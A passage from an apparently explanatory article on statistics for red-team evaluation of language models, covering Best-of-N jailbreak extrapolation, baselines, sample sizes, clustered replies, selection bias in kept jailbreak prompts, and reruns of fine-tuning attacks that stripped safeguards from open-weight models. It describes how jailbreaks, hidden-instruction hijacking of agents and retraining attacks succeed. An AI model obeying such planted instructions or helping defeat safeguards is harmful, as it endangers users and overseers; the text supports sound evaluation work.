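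In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) argues that the Beta distribution is the wrong shape even for ordinary Best-of-N attacks. In Biroli's model, the failure probabilities follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms follow a bell curve). This distribution implies fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does, so the share of requests still unbroken shrinks faster and faster relative to a fixed power of K. Biroli used the model to extrapolate from at most 100 tries to 10,000 on small open models, mostly with an attack that adds noise to the model's internal representation of the text.

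If Biroli is right, the Beta model should tend to predict too little success at large K. It did so in 9 of the 12 combinations Feng and colleagues tested, although most of the errors were small and the largest was about six points. An error of that size may be acceptable when estimating how often an attacker will eventually succeed, but it could exceed the difference between an attack and its baseline when both are close to 100%. Someone who only wants to know whether the attack has an effect can avoid extrapolation by comparing the attack with its baseline at a number of tries they have actually run.

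### Attackers who retry

One objection is that real attackers do try again, so the many-try rate is the realistic one. CAISI argues that if an attacker can easily repeat attempts against an agent, one is more likely to succeed eventually, and a one-attempt test may understate the risk. An attacker who hides instructions on a public web page, for example, gets another try whenever another agent reads the page. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against every model.

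The objection is correct about exposure, the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. A company deciding whether a system is safe to release needs to know its exposure, but may not need to know whether the attack or mere persistence caused a failure. The right K then depends on the attacker. Anthropic warns that its tests with 200 attempts per scenario are deliberately generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they target and risk detection when they keep trying.

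But the company can't tell from exposure how much the attack contributed, because someone who only resends the request also gets K tries. For Best-of-N on Llama 3.1 8B, exposure within 100 tries was 89%, and resending the request unchanged was enough to reach 52 of those 89 points. Attribution therefore requires a baseline with the same K, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend also reporting a one-try baseline.

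The competition result is an extreme case. Each model faced an average of about 19,000 attempts. At that number, the chance of at least one success would be 98% even if each attempt had a one-in-5,000 chance. Attacks succeeded at least once against every model, which shows that none is immune. To tell how much the attackers' skill mattered, one would need to know how often the same agents take the same harmful actions when nobody has planted instructions.

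In tests of hidden instructions, that rate is often close to zero because an agent is unlikely to send private files to a stranger by accident, so exposure and the attack's effect are nearly the same. But with many tries, even a very low baseline matters. If an agent took the harmful action in one of every 1,000 ordinary runs, it would do so at least once in 200 runs about 18% of the time. That is more than half of the 32.5% that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 on coding tasks. A few dozen control runs would probably not reveal a baseline of one in 1,000.

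## How many samples are needed

Suppose a model fails in 3 of 10 attacked runs and in none of 10 control runs. Chance alone could easily produce this difference. If the attack has no effect, the three failures were equally likely to fall on any 3 of the 20 runs. All three fall on attacked runs in 120 of the 1,140 possible arrangements (10.5%), and all three fall on control runs in another 120. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.21, the two-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test. This is the probability of a difference at least as extreme as the observed one if the attack has no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

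With ten runs under attack, ten control runs and no control failures, the tester needs 5 failures under attack to get a p-value below 0.05 (p = 0.03). An attack that makes the model fail 30% of the time will produce 5 or more failures in only about 15% of such tests. This percentage is the test's statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Twenty runs in each condition would raise the power to about 76%.

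Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the ten-run test, every significant result shows a failure rate of at least 50%, although the true rate is 30%. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that low-power experiments exaggerate effects this way because only unusually large estimates pass the threshold.

### Intervals and sample sizes

A confidence interval shows how little ten runs can establish. For k failures in n runs, with p̂ = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

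[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 11% to 60% for 3 failures in 10 runs, and from 0% to 28% for 0 in 10. The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 0 in 10 an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that ten runs without a failure prove the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that methods of this kind usually produce error bars that are much too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points.

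To plan a test, the tester chooses a baseline rate p₀ and a rate under attack p₁ that the test should be able to tell apart. The number of independent runs needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting an attack that raises the failure rate from 2% to 5% takes about 590 runs per condition, with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power. This comes from (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.02)², where 1.96 sets the false alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. The tester would then expect about 12 failures without the attack and 30 with it. With only 100 runs per condition, the expected counts are 2 and 5, and the power falls to about 20%.

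| Failure rate without attack | Failure rate under attack | Independent runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60 |
| 10% | 20% | 200 |
| 2% | 5% | 590 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 20% | 23% | 2,900 |

Halving the gap between the failure rates with and without an attack roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. Detecting a three-point gap also takes about five times as many runs when the baseline failure rate is 20% as when it is 2%, because rates nearer 50% vary more from sample to sample.

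Jarmak advises testers to choose, before they see any results, the smallest difference that would change their decision. Calculating power afterward from the observed difference is circular because it mostly restates the p-value.

Popular safety tests are often too small to detect changes in the rate of rare failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight public test suites to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for a suite with 250 prompts to 59.3% for one with 2,100. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, had 22.6%. Reaching 80% power with a two-sided test would take 4,670 prompts per model. If the starting rate is 8%, half of the suites are large enough.

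These figures depend on assumed failure rates. Of the smallest and largest suites, one tests whether models refuse harmless requests and the other is a multiple-choice exam, so neither measures compliance with harmful requests. But the same arithmetic applies to attacks. A tester who runs AdvBench once with an attack and once without it will usually miss a rise in the failure rate from 0.5% to 1%.

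### When there are no failures

If a model shows no failures in n independent runs, one can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, zero failures in 300 runs puts the rate below about 1%. This is called the rule of three. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

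Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Composer*, tested combinations of defenses for AI agents, with 40 runs for each type of attack. They point out that if an attack never succeeds in 40 runs, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 8.8%. The rule of three gives 7.5% because it leaves a 5% chance of error above the bound, while the 8.8% figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, which leaves only 2.5%.

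The bound applies only to further runs of the same kind. Standard attacks never succeeded in 240 runs against one combination of four defenses, but attacks tailored to that combination succeeded in 8 of 100. The protected agent completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, so the attacks may have failed partly because it did so little.

How informative a clean baseline is therefore depends on its size. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure. Kaur argues that clean results still have some value. Zero failures in 520 prompts favors a failure rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favors 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

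### When the difference is not significant

Suppose a model fails in 4 of 50 attacked runs and 2 of 50 control runs. The difference is far from significant, but the attack may still be effective. A 95% interval for the effect, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from about −7 to +15 percentage points. The attack could have tripled the failure rate or reduced it, and 50 runs per condition are too few to determine which.

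To show that an attack has little or no effect, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester first chooses a margin, such as 3 percentage points, below which a change in the failure rate wouldn't matter. The tester then usually runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the attack raises the failure rate by 3 points or more, and one of the hypothesis that it lowers the rate by at least that much. If the tests reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the tester can conclude that the effect lies within the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval fits between −3 and +3.

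With 55 failures in 1,000 attacked runs and 50 in 1,000 control runs, the 90% interval for the difference in failure rates is about −1.1 to +2.1 percentage points. This falls within the equivalence margin, so the attack counts as equivalent to no attack. If the true failure rate is 5% in both conditions, about 900 runs in each give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. The margin has to be set before the interval is known, because someone who has seen the interval can always choose a margin wide enough to contain it.

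### Replies to the same request

The formulas so far assume independent runs. Twenty replies to one request aren't independent evidence about harmful requests in general, because they all share that request's difficulty. If a model almost always refuses the request, the twentieth refusal adds very little evidence about how it responds to others.

Suppose a tester samples m replies to each of N requests drawn at random. Let B be the variance of the failure probabilities between requests, and let W be the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the variance from sampling replies to a single request. The variance of the measured failure rate is then

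(B + W/m) / N

More replies shrink only the second term. The correlation between two replies to the same request is ρ = B / (B + W). It is 0 if every request has the same failure probability and 1 if each request either always fails or never does. Since B and W add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average failure rate, the variance can also be written as

p̄(1 − p̄) / (Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The fraction is the variance for Nm independent replies, and the bracket, called the design effect, is the factor by which clustering increases it. With 50 requests, 20 replies each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. The 1,000 replies therefore give only as much precision as 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95, independent ones. Treating all 1,000 as independent makes the interval more than three times too narrow.

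Measured values of ρ vary a lot:

- Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found values from 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.
- In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, ρ was 0.258. That was enough to reduce 2,400 answers to 120 prompts to the equivalent of 407.
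- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports values from 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same item ten times. The ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

None of these studies used harmful requests, but the AIRBench results that Broadwater and Broadwater published for Qwen 2.5 7B allow a rough estimate of ρ for such requests. A Beta distribution with an average failure rate of 7.5% matches the number of prompts that failed at least once in five replies if ρ is about 0.6. So the value of 0.5 in the example is plausible, though ρ could be very different for another model or set of requests.

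### More requests or more replies

The best way to split 1,000 replies, if new requests cost nothing, is to use each request once. This table again assumes ρ = 0.5:

| Requests | Replies to each | Worth in independent replies | Limit with unlimited replies to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 333 | 400 |
| 100 | 10 | 182 | 200 |
| 50 | 20 | 95 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

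Sampling more replies per request can't raise the effective sample size above N/ρ, where N is the number of requests and ρ is the correlation between replies to the same request. If ρ is 0.5, a tester with 50 requests who goes from 20 replies per request to 2,000 gains the equivalent of about five more independent replies.

New requests do cost something, since somebody has to write them and check that they are harmful. Let a new request cost c and a reply cost r. A budget then pays for N = budget / (c + mr) requests, and the variance is proportional to

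(B + W/m)(c + mr) = Bc + Wr + Brm + Wc/m

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when Br = Wc/m², which gives

m = √[(W/B) × (c/r)] = √[((1 − ρ)/ρ) × (c/r)]

Zhou and colleagues derive the same rule. If ρ is 0.5 and a new request takes as many resources as 25 replies, the tester should sample five replies to each request. If ρ is 0.8, the best number is two or three. The tester needs at least two replies per request to estimate ρ, and Zhou and colleagues found that a pilot with two or three runs per problem gave a usable estimate.

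The advice changes if the tester only wants the failure rate on these particular requests. The variation between requests then isn't sampling error, so the variance falls to W/(Nm), and more replies keep reducing it toward zero. A developer who wants to know whether an update fixed 50 known problem requests should keep resampling those 50. Zhou and colleagues found that, on their programming problems, an interval that treats all runs as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

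### Comparing request by request

Testers normally send the same requests with and without the attack, so they can subtract one failure rate from the other for each request. This removes much of the variation caused by some requests being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this method for comparing two models, and it works equally well for comparing two conditions on one model.

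Let dᵢ be the failure rate on request i under attack minus the rate without it. The average of n such differences has a standard error, or typical sampling error, equal to the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √n. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the average, or further when n is small.

In the invented five-request test from the first section, the attack raised the failure rate by 22 points, and the differences for the single requests were 90, 20, 0, 0 and 0 points. The interval around the 22 points depends on what the tester assumes:

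| Assumption | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| All replies are independent | 7 to 37 |
| The claim covers only these five requests | 10 to 34 |
| The claim covers similar requests in general | −26 to 70 |

The attack clearly works on the first request, but five requests give almost no information about how often it would work on others. A tester who used the first interval would wrongly report a significant effect on harmful requests in general.

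Jarmak describes a real case of this size. One setup of a coding agent beat another by 0.054 on a family of five tasks, mostly because of a 0.300 advantage on one task. After three runs per setup, the overall gap was 0.0035 and the advantage on that task was gone. Jarmak averaged the three repeats for each task, which left five paired differences to analyze instead of fifteen.

#### McNemar's test

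With one reply per request in each condition, every request has one of four outcomes. Suppose 100 requests give these counts:

| | Refuses under attack | Fails under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses without attack | 78 | 10 |
| Fails without attack | 2 | 10 |

McNemar's test uses only the 12 requests whose outcomes differ. If the attack has no effect, each of these requests is equally likely to have failed only under attack or only in the control. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2, in either direction, is then 0.04. Fisher's test on the totals, 20 failures against 12, ignores the pairing and gives a p-value of about 0.18.

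McNemar's test treats each pair as independent, so a tester shouldn't apply it to 20 pairs of replies from the same request. A permutation test on the differences dᵢ avoids this problem. It repeatedly flips their signs at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the five invented requests, the p-value is 0.5 because only two of the differences are nonzero.

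#### Clustered standard errors

Requests can also be related to each other. A test might translate each request into ten languages, or fill one template with 25 different topics. Miller handles such groups with a clustered standard error:

SE(clustered) = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)]

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of scores, s̄ is their average, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different scores in the same group. If the scores in a group tend to lie on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores in a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. For a paired test, the differences dᵢ take the place of the scores.

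Miller's clustered standard error was 1.34 points on a reading test with several questions about each passage, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula. On a math test that repeated each question in several languages, it was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86.

Probes in an adaptive attack also form a group. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the reply to the previous one, has run only one trial. A second trial requires starting the whole procedure again.

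#### The smallest detectable effect

Miller combines these ideas into a formula for the smallest effect that a paired test can detect with 80% power, the minimum detectable effect:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √[(ω² + W₁/m + W₀/m) / n]

W₁ and W₀ are the sampling variances with and without the attack, and ω² is the variance of the true effect between requests. In Miller's example, n is 198 questions, ω² is 1/9 and both sampling variances are 1/6. Sampling ten replies per question instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Unlimited replies would lower it only to about 6.6. A tester could also reach 7.5 points by asking about 620 questions once in each condition, which takes roughly a third as many replies as asking 198 questions ten times.

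Those values assume that failure probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which is unrealistic for harmful requests that a model nearly always refuses. But the formula still shows that in an attack test, another reply to an existing request helps as much as a new request if the attack raises every request's failure probability by the same amount, because ω² is then zero. When the attack works on only a few requests, ω² is large and only new requests help much.

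Lowering the temperature doesn't get around this. Miller considers true/false questions where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. This turns the sampling noise into differences between questions, which resampling can't reduce.

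### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester who checks the p-value after every batch and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will often find an effect that isn't there, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. For an attack that has no effect, checking five times at equal intervals produces a significant result about 14% of the time, checking ten times does so about 19% of the time, and checking indefinitely will eventually produce one.

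Stopping at the first failure also biases the measured rate upward. Suppose a request fails 5% of the time. If a tester resends it until it fails, then divides one failure by the number of tries, the result averages about 16%. Many automated attacks stop at the first success, so this mistake is easy to make with their logs.

Sequential tests let a tester look at the results early without raising the false alarm rate. The simplest kind fixes the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter threshold at each one. For example, with five equally spaced looks, requiring a p-value below 0.016 at each look keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

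Other tests remain valid however often the tester checks the results. In one such test, the tester compares pairs of runs, one with the attack and one without. The score starts at 1, and the tester multiplies it by 1.6 whenever only the attacked run fails and by 0.4 whenever only the control run fails. If the attack has no effect, these two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected score stays at 1 and the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore stop and report an effect as soon as the score reaches 20. Seven pairs in a row in which only the attacked run fails are enough, since 1.6⁷ is about 27. A one-sided test would need only five, but its sample size must be fixed in advance.

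*CITE* (2026) develops a method of this type for repeated samples of a model's answer. On one data set, the method reached a conclusion in at least 98% of cases, after about 12 samples on average. On another, its rate of reaching a conclusion was up to 8.7 percentage points lower than that of a method valid only for a fixed sample size.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian alternative, in which testing stops once the estimate is precise enough. It argues that Bayesian conclusions don't depend on why data collection ended, as long as the items come in random order and the model doesn't change during the test. But this doesn't limit the false alarm rate of a tester who stops at the first favorable result, so stopping at a set precision is safer. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) acknowledges that any method that stops early can also end at a different point each time,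 which makes a test harder to reproduce.

### What testers do in practice

Most benchmark authors skip these steps. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of those benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

AI companies' safety reports often leave out the exact numbers of failures and trials that readers need. Kaur looked at nine such documents and found only one result that included both. Anthropic's Claude 2 failed on 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five replies to each prompt, so the failure rate per reply could be anywhere from 0.24% (one bad reply for each of the four prompts) to 1.2% (all five).

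In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) trained a model to write hidden instructions that hijack AI agents. They give a Wilson interval for every success rate in their main results and use McNemar's test to compare their attack with the strongest older attack that uses a fixed template. On three models, with 949 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal, the p-values were below 0.0001. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 144 pairs, the success rates were 12.6% (interval 8% to 19%) for their attack and 5.7% (3% to 11%) for the older one. These intervals overlap, but the difference is still significant under the paired test (p = 0.031).

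The p-values in that analysis are probably too small, because the 949 pairs come from only 97 user tasks and so aren't independent. The new attack also got up to 260 tries per pair, while the templates were fixed texts. A small p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the difference, but it doesn't show whether the new attack is better or just had more tries.

*Mind the GAP* (2026), a study of harmful actions by agents, reports that the smallest effect it could detect was 10 to 13 percentage points, with about 252 runs per model and condition. It acknowledges that its main test ignores the correlation between the three runs of each setup. With only one run per setup, all but the three smallest of the 16 significant results remained significant. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a study of defenses against jailbreaks, uses Wilson intervals because many of its rates are near 0% or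 100%, but its significance tests are unpaired.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library that calculates Wilson intervals, McNemar and permutation tests, clustered intervals and sample sizes from a table with one row per item. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalyzed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. After correction for the 36 possible comparisons between the models, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't significant. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, too small to establish even with 14,000 questions.

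Chandrahas had only the overall scores and so couldn't use a paired test, which might have shown that some of those gaps were significant. The same problem arises whenever testers publish an attack success rate without the results for each request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping those results, and say researchers without the necessary records should describe the differences they saw without claiming statistical significance.

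## Retesting attacks that were selected because they worked

The usual sample-size formulas assume that the tester chose which prompts to measure before seeing any results. People who search for attacks instead try many prompts and keep the ones that work. They then often count the success that led them to keep a prompt as evidence that it works.

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts once each, and every one has a 1% chance of producing a failure. About 10 will succeed. They are no better than the other 990, so each still has a 1% chance if sent again, and there is about a 90% chance that none of the 10 works a second time.

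Now suppose that 10 of the 1,000 prompts work half of the time and the other 990 work 1% of the time. About 15 prompts will pass the single trial, 5 from the first group and 10 from the second. On a retest, those 15 will succeed about 17% of the time on average, which is far below the 100% they scored when the tester picked them but well above the 1.5% average of all the candidates. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Prompts chosen for an extreme result got it partly by being effective and partly by luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next trial.

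If a tester keeps every prompt that succeeds on one try, the expected success rate of the kept prompts on a new try is

p̄ + V / p̄

where p̄ is the average success probability of all the candidates and V is the variance of those probabilities. When every candidate is equally good, V is zero and selection achieves nothing. The formula also holds for a search that tries random variants of a request and stops at the first success. A log entry such as "broken after 412 tries" describes the search, and the tester has tried the winning prompt only once.

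### How often kept prompts work again

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced the attack that scrambles a request at random until the model complies. They also took prompts that had worked and sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. The prompts produced harmful replies only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate ranged from 14.9% on Gemini Pro to 46.0% on Claude Sonnet. At temperature 0, prompts tended to either work or fail consistently.

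Hughes and colleagues seem only half right to conclude that the attack exploits randomness instead of finding reliable patterns. The kept prompts worked 24.3% of the time when retested on GPT-4o. But when the researchers sent the unmodified requests 500 times each, only about 2.5% of the requests ever produced a harmful reply. If scrambling did nothing, the kept prompts would have worked about as rarely as the unmodified requests. So the scrambling did help, unless the judge kept misreading the same kind of reply, which resampling wouldn't reveal.

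How much of a kept prompt's success is luck depends on the model. Biroli tested 100 random edits of each request, with 300 replies to each edit, and fitted a formula for how success rates vary between edits. The fitted values give these rates for a typical request at temperature 1:

| Model | Average edit works | Edit kept after one success works |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.3% | 6.2% |
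| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 33% |

On Gemma, nearly all edits are about equally good, so a success says almost nothing about the edit that produced it. On Llama, a kept edit is more than four times as good as an average one, and still fails two times out of three. (These edits added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, so scrambled letters might give other numbers.)

The same effect makes defenses look more effective than they are. If a tester collects prompts that worked once on GPT-4o and resends them with a new defense switched on, the defense will appear to stop three quarters of them even if it does nothing. The tester also has to resend the prompts without the defense.

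*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) describes a collection of this kind. The researchers made 795,000 scrambled versions of 159 requests, ran them on Llama 3 8B and labeled 26,946 of them (3.4%) successful. They then tested a defense on 1,000 of the successes and 1,000 of the failures. Many of those successes would probably fail on a second try, and some of the failures would succeed. This matters less here because the defense evaluates the prompt, and the researchers also tested it on 1,590 prompts that they hadn't sorted by result.

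### Picking the best of several attacks

Selection also inflates the measured success rates of whole attacks. Suppose a tester tries 16 versions of an attack, each on its own sample of 50 requests, and all 16 have a true success rate of 30%. The highest measured rate among them will be about 41% on average.

This is the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. If the candidates' true rates have standard deviation s, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation e, the best of K candidates overstates its own true rate by about

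κ e² / √(s² + e²)

where κ is about 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16. In the example, s is zero and e is 6.5 points, so the overstatement is about 11 points. If the true rates also varied by 6.5 points, it would fall to about 8, because the winner would then be more likely to deserve its place.

Hu and Tang measured the effect on ordinary tasks, such as classifying questions and solving math problems. Language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept whichever version scored best on a small set of items. When that set had 16 items, the final version scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on 600 new items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The study didn't involve attacks, but a program that rewrites a jailbreak and keeps the best-scoring version selects in the same way.

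*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the winning candidate's score on the items used to choose it from the score one should expect if the whole search were run again and its winner tested on new items. A claim that an attack method works is about new items, so the first score is the wrong one to report. To avoid this error, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues freeze the shortlist when the search ends and bring in items that the search never used. They split those items many times, each time choosing a candidate on one part and scoring it on the other.

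### Testing many attacks at once

If a tester runs 20 useless attacks and tests each for significance at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. If the tester publishes only the significant results, readers can't tell them from real effects.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is a little more generous. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/20 and accepts everything up to that rank. Here are the five smallest p-values from an invented test of 20 attacks, with the threshold that each method applies:

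| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0021 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0050 |
| 0.0027 | 0.0025 | 0.0028 | 0.0075 |
| 0.0090 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 | 0.0100 |
| 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.0031 | 0.0125 |

All five pass the uncorrected threshold of 0.05. Two pass with the Bonferroni correction, three with Holm and four with Benjamini-Hochberg. Bonferroni and Holm keep the chance of any false finding at or below 5%. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the expected share of false findings among the results that pass at or below 5%, if the tests are independent or related in certain ways.

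Use of the Holm correction is appropriate for claiming that a particular attack works. It never accepts fewer findings than Bonferroni, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except simplicity. Benjamini-Hochberg is suitable for choosing attacks to study further, when a few false positives are acceptable. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) applies this looser kind of control to searches for model behaviors.

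Whichever method the tester uses, the correction has to cover every comparison made, including those left out of the write-up. Chandrahas, for example, corrected for all 36 pairs of models in the MMLU ranking, not just the eight adjacent pairs. This rule is hard to follow in an attack search, because a tester who has spent hours rewording prompts may not know how many comparisons they made.

### Retesting on fresh data

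A fresh retest avoids most of this bookkeeping. The tester didn't use the new replies to choose the prompts, so those replies give an unbiased estimate of each chosen prompt's success rate, no matter how many prompts the tester tried before.

In the example with 10 good prompts among 1,000, the tester could send each of the 15 survivors 20 more times. A prompt that works 1% of the time has about a one-in-1,000 chance of succeeding three or more times in 20, while one that works half the time almost certainly will. The whole procedure takes 1,300 replies, compared with 20,000 for testing every candidate 20 times. But about half of the good prompts fail the single first trial and never get a retest.

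The original success shouldn't count toward the final rate. If a kept prompt succeeds in 3 of 20 new tries, its measured rate is 3 in 20, not 4 in 21. If the tester retests many kept prompts and reports only the best, the result still needs a correction. A small retest is unbiased but imprecise. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, but single estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

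How a tester should retest an attack depends on the claim. New replies to a prompt are enough to show that the prompt works. To show that a template works on harmful requests in general, the tester needs requests that nobody used when choosing the template. A claim about the search method requires rerunning the whole search with new seeds, because the original run may have been lucky. Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating complete runs and using one evaluation to guide an attack and a separate one to report its success. Otherwise the search can favor attacks that exploit the judge's mistakes, and those mistakes then count as successes.

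A retest can also fail because the model has changed. After the release of *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public collection of jailbreaks and test results, the success rate of GCG on OpenAI's GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches. Failing to reproduce those jailbreaks later would therefore not show that the original successes were luck. Resampling a kept prompt on the day it first works helps distinguish the two explanations, because a later drop then points to a change in the model.

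The opposite mistake is to run a retest that can't fail. The early runs by Zhang, Liu and colleagues sent one fixed text 100 times at temperature zero, so they would have seemed to confirm almost any success.

### Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row

Monteuuis and colleagues studied unreliable jailbreaks in *The Great Pretender* (May 2026). They had noticed that a prompt might work in only 5 of 10 tries even though its attack had a published success rate of 80%. To find out why, they ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using five seeds and two versions of Meta's Llama Guard as judges.

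Monteuuis and colleagues' metric, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a success only if the judge returns "harmful" k times in a row. Requiring ten such verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, which they interpret as the amount by which a single verdict inflates the rate. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 mattered even more, lowering the success rate by up to 54 points.

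With the judge at temperature zero, however, the drop disappeared, and ten verdicts gave the same rate as one. If the ten verdicts had been about ten new replies, the model's own sampling would have caused some disagreement even with a perfectly consistent judge. The drop therefore reflects noise in the judge and can't explain why a prompt works in only 5 of 10 tries.

The ten-verdict rule also does not correct the one-verdict rate, because it measures a different quantity. If the judge flags a reply as harmful with probability q, it does so ten times in a row with probability q¹⁰. For q = 90% that is 35%, and for q = 50% it is 0.1%. Likewise, a prompt that works 90% of the time works ten times in a row only 35% of the time, but its success rate is still 90%. The tester can average the ten verdicts to reduce the noise without changing what is measured.

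An appendix to the study shows that, as k grows, the rule counts only cases that succeed every time. That can be useful to someone who needs a dependable attack. But with a large k, the rule will usually exclude a harmful reply that the judge recognizes nine times out of ten.

The study's other use of repeated verdicts is more convincing. Requiring the search to collect ten harmful verdicts instead of one before accepting a prompt raised the final success rate by up to 30 points. A search that stops at the first harmful verdict sometimes stops because the judge made an error, and requiring more harmful verdicts makes it continue. Two "Best-of-N" results are therefore hard to compare unless both teams report how many harmful verdicts their searches required.

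The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Some comparisons use only ten prompts. The study's formula for confidence intervals assumes 1,000 prompts with five seeds each and treats the 5,000 results as independent, although runs on the same prompt are related. Monteuuis and colleagues also leave open whether commercial models with stronger safety training would behave the same way.

### Published results under new seeds

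The clearest published replication failures involve defenses. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) reran the tests of two methods meant to keep a downloadable model safe even if someone trains it further on harmful material.

The original test of one method, RepNoise, had no randomness because the code always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack five times. At two of the three training speeds they tried, the most successful run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one.

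The other method, TAR, tries to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. The researchers tested it with a multiple-choice biology exam, on which guessing scores about 25%. The original paper reported that two attacks failed completely and a third raised the score to about 45%. When the researchers ran each attack with five seeds, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the model's score before TAR. For both defenses, the originally reported numbers fell within the range of the reruns but happened to favor the defense.

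For a claim that a defense withstands attack, the highest of five runs is the result that matters, because an attacker who retrains a model can keep the best version, and its weights won't change afterward. The average would better describe a typical attack, since the highest run is a selected result.

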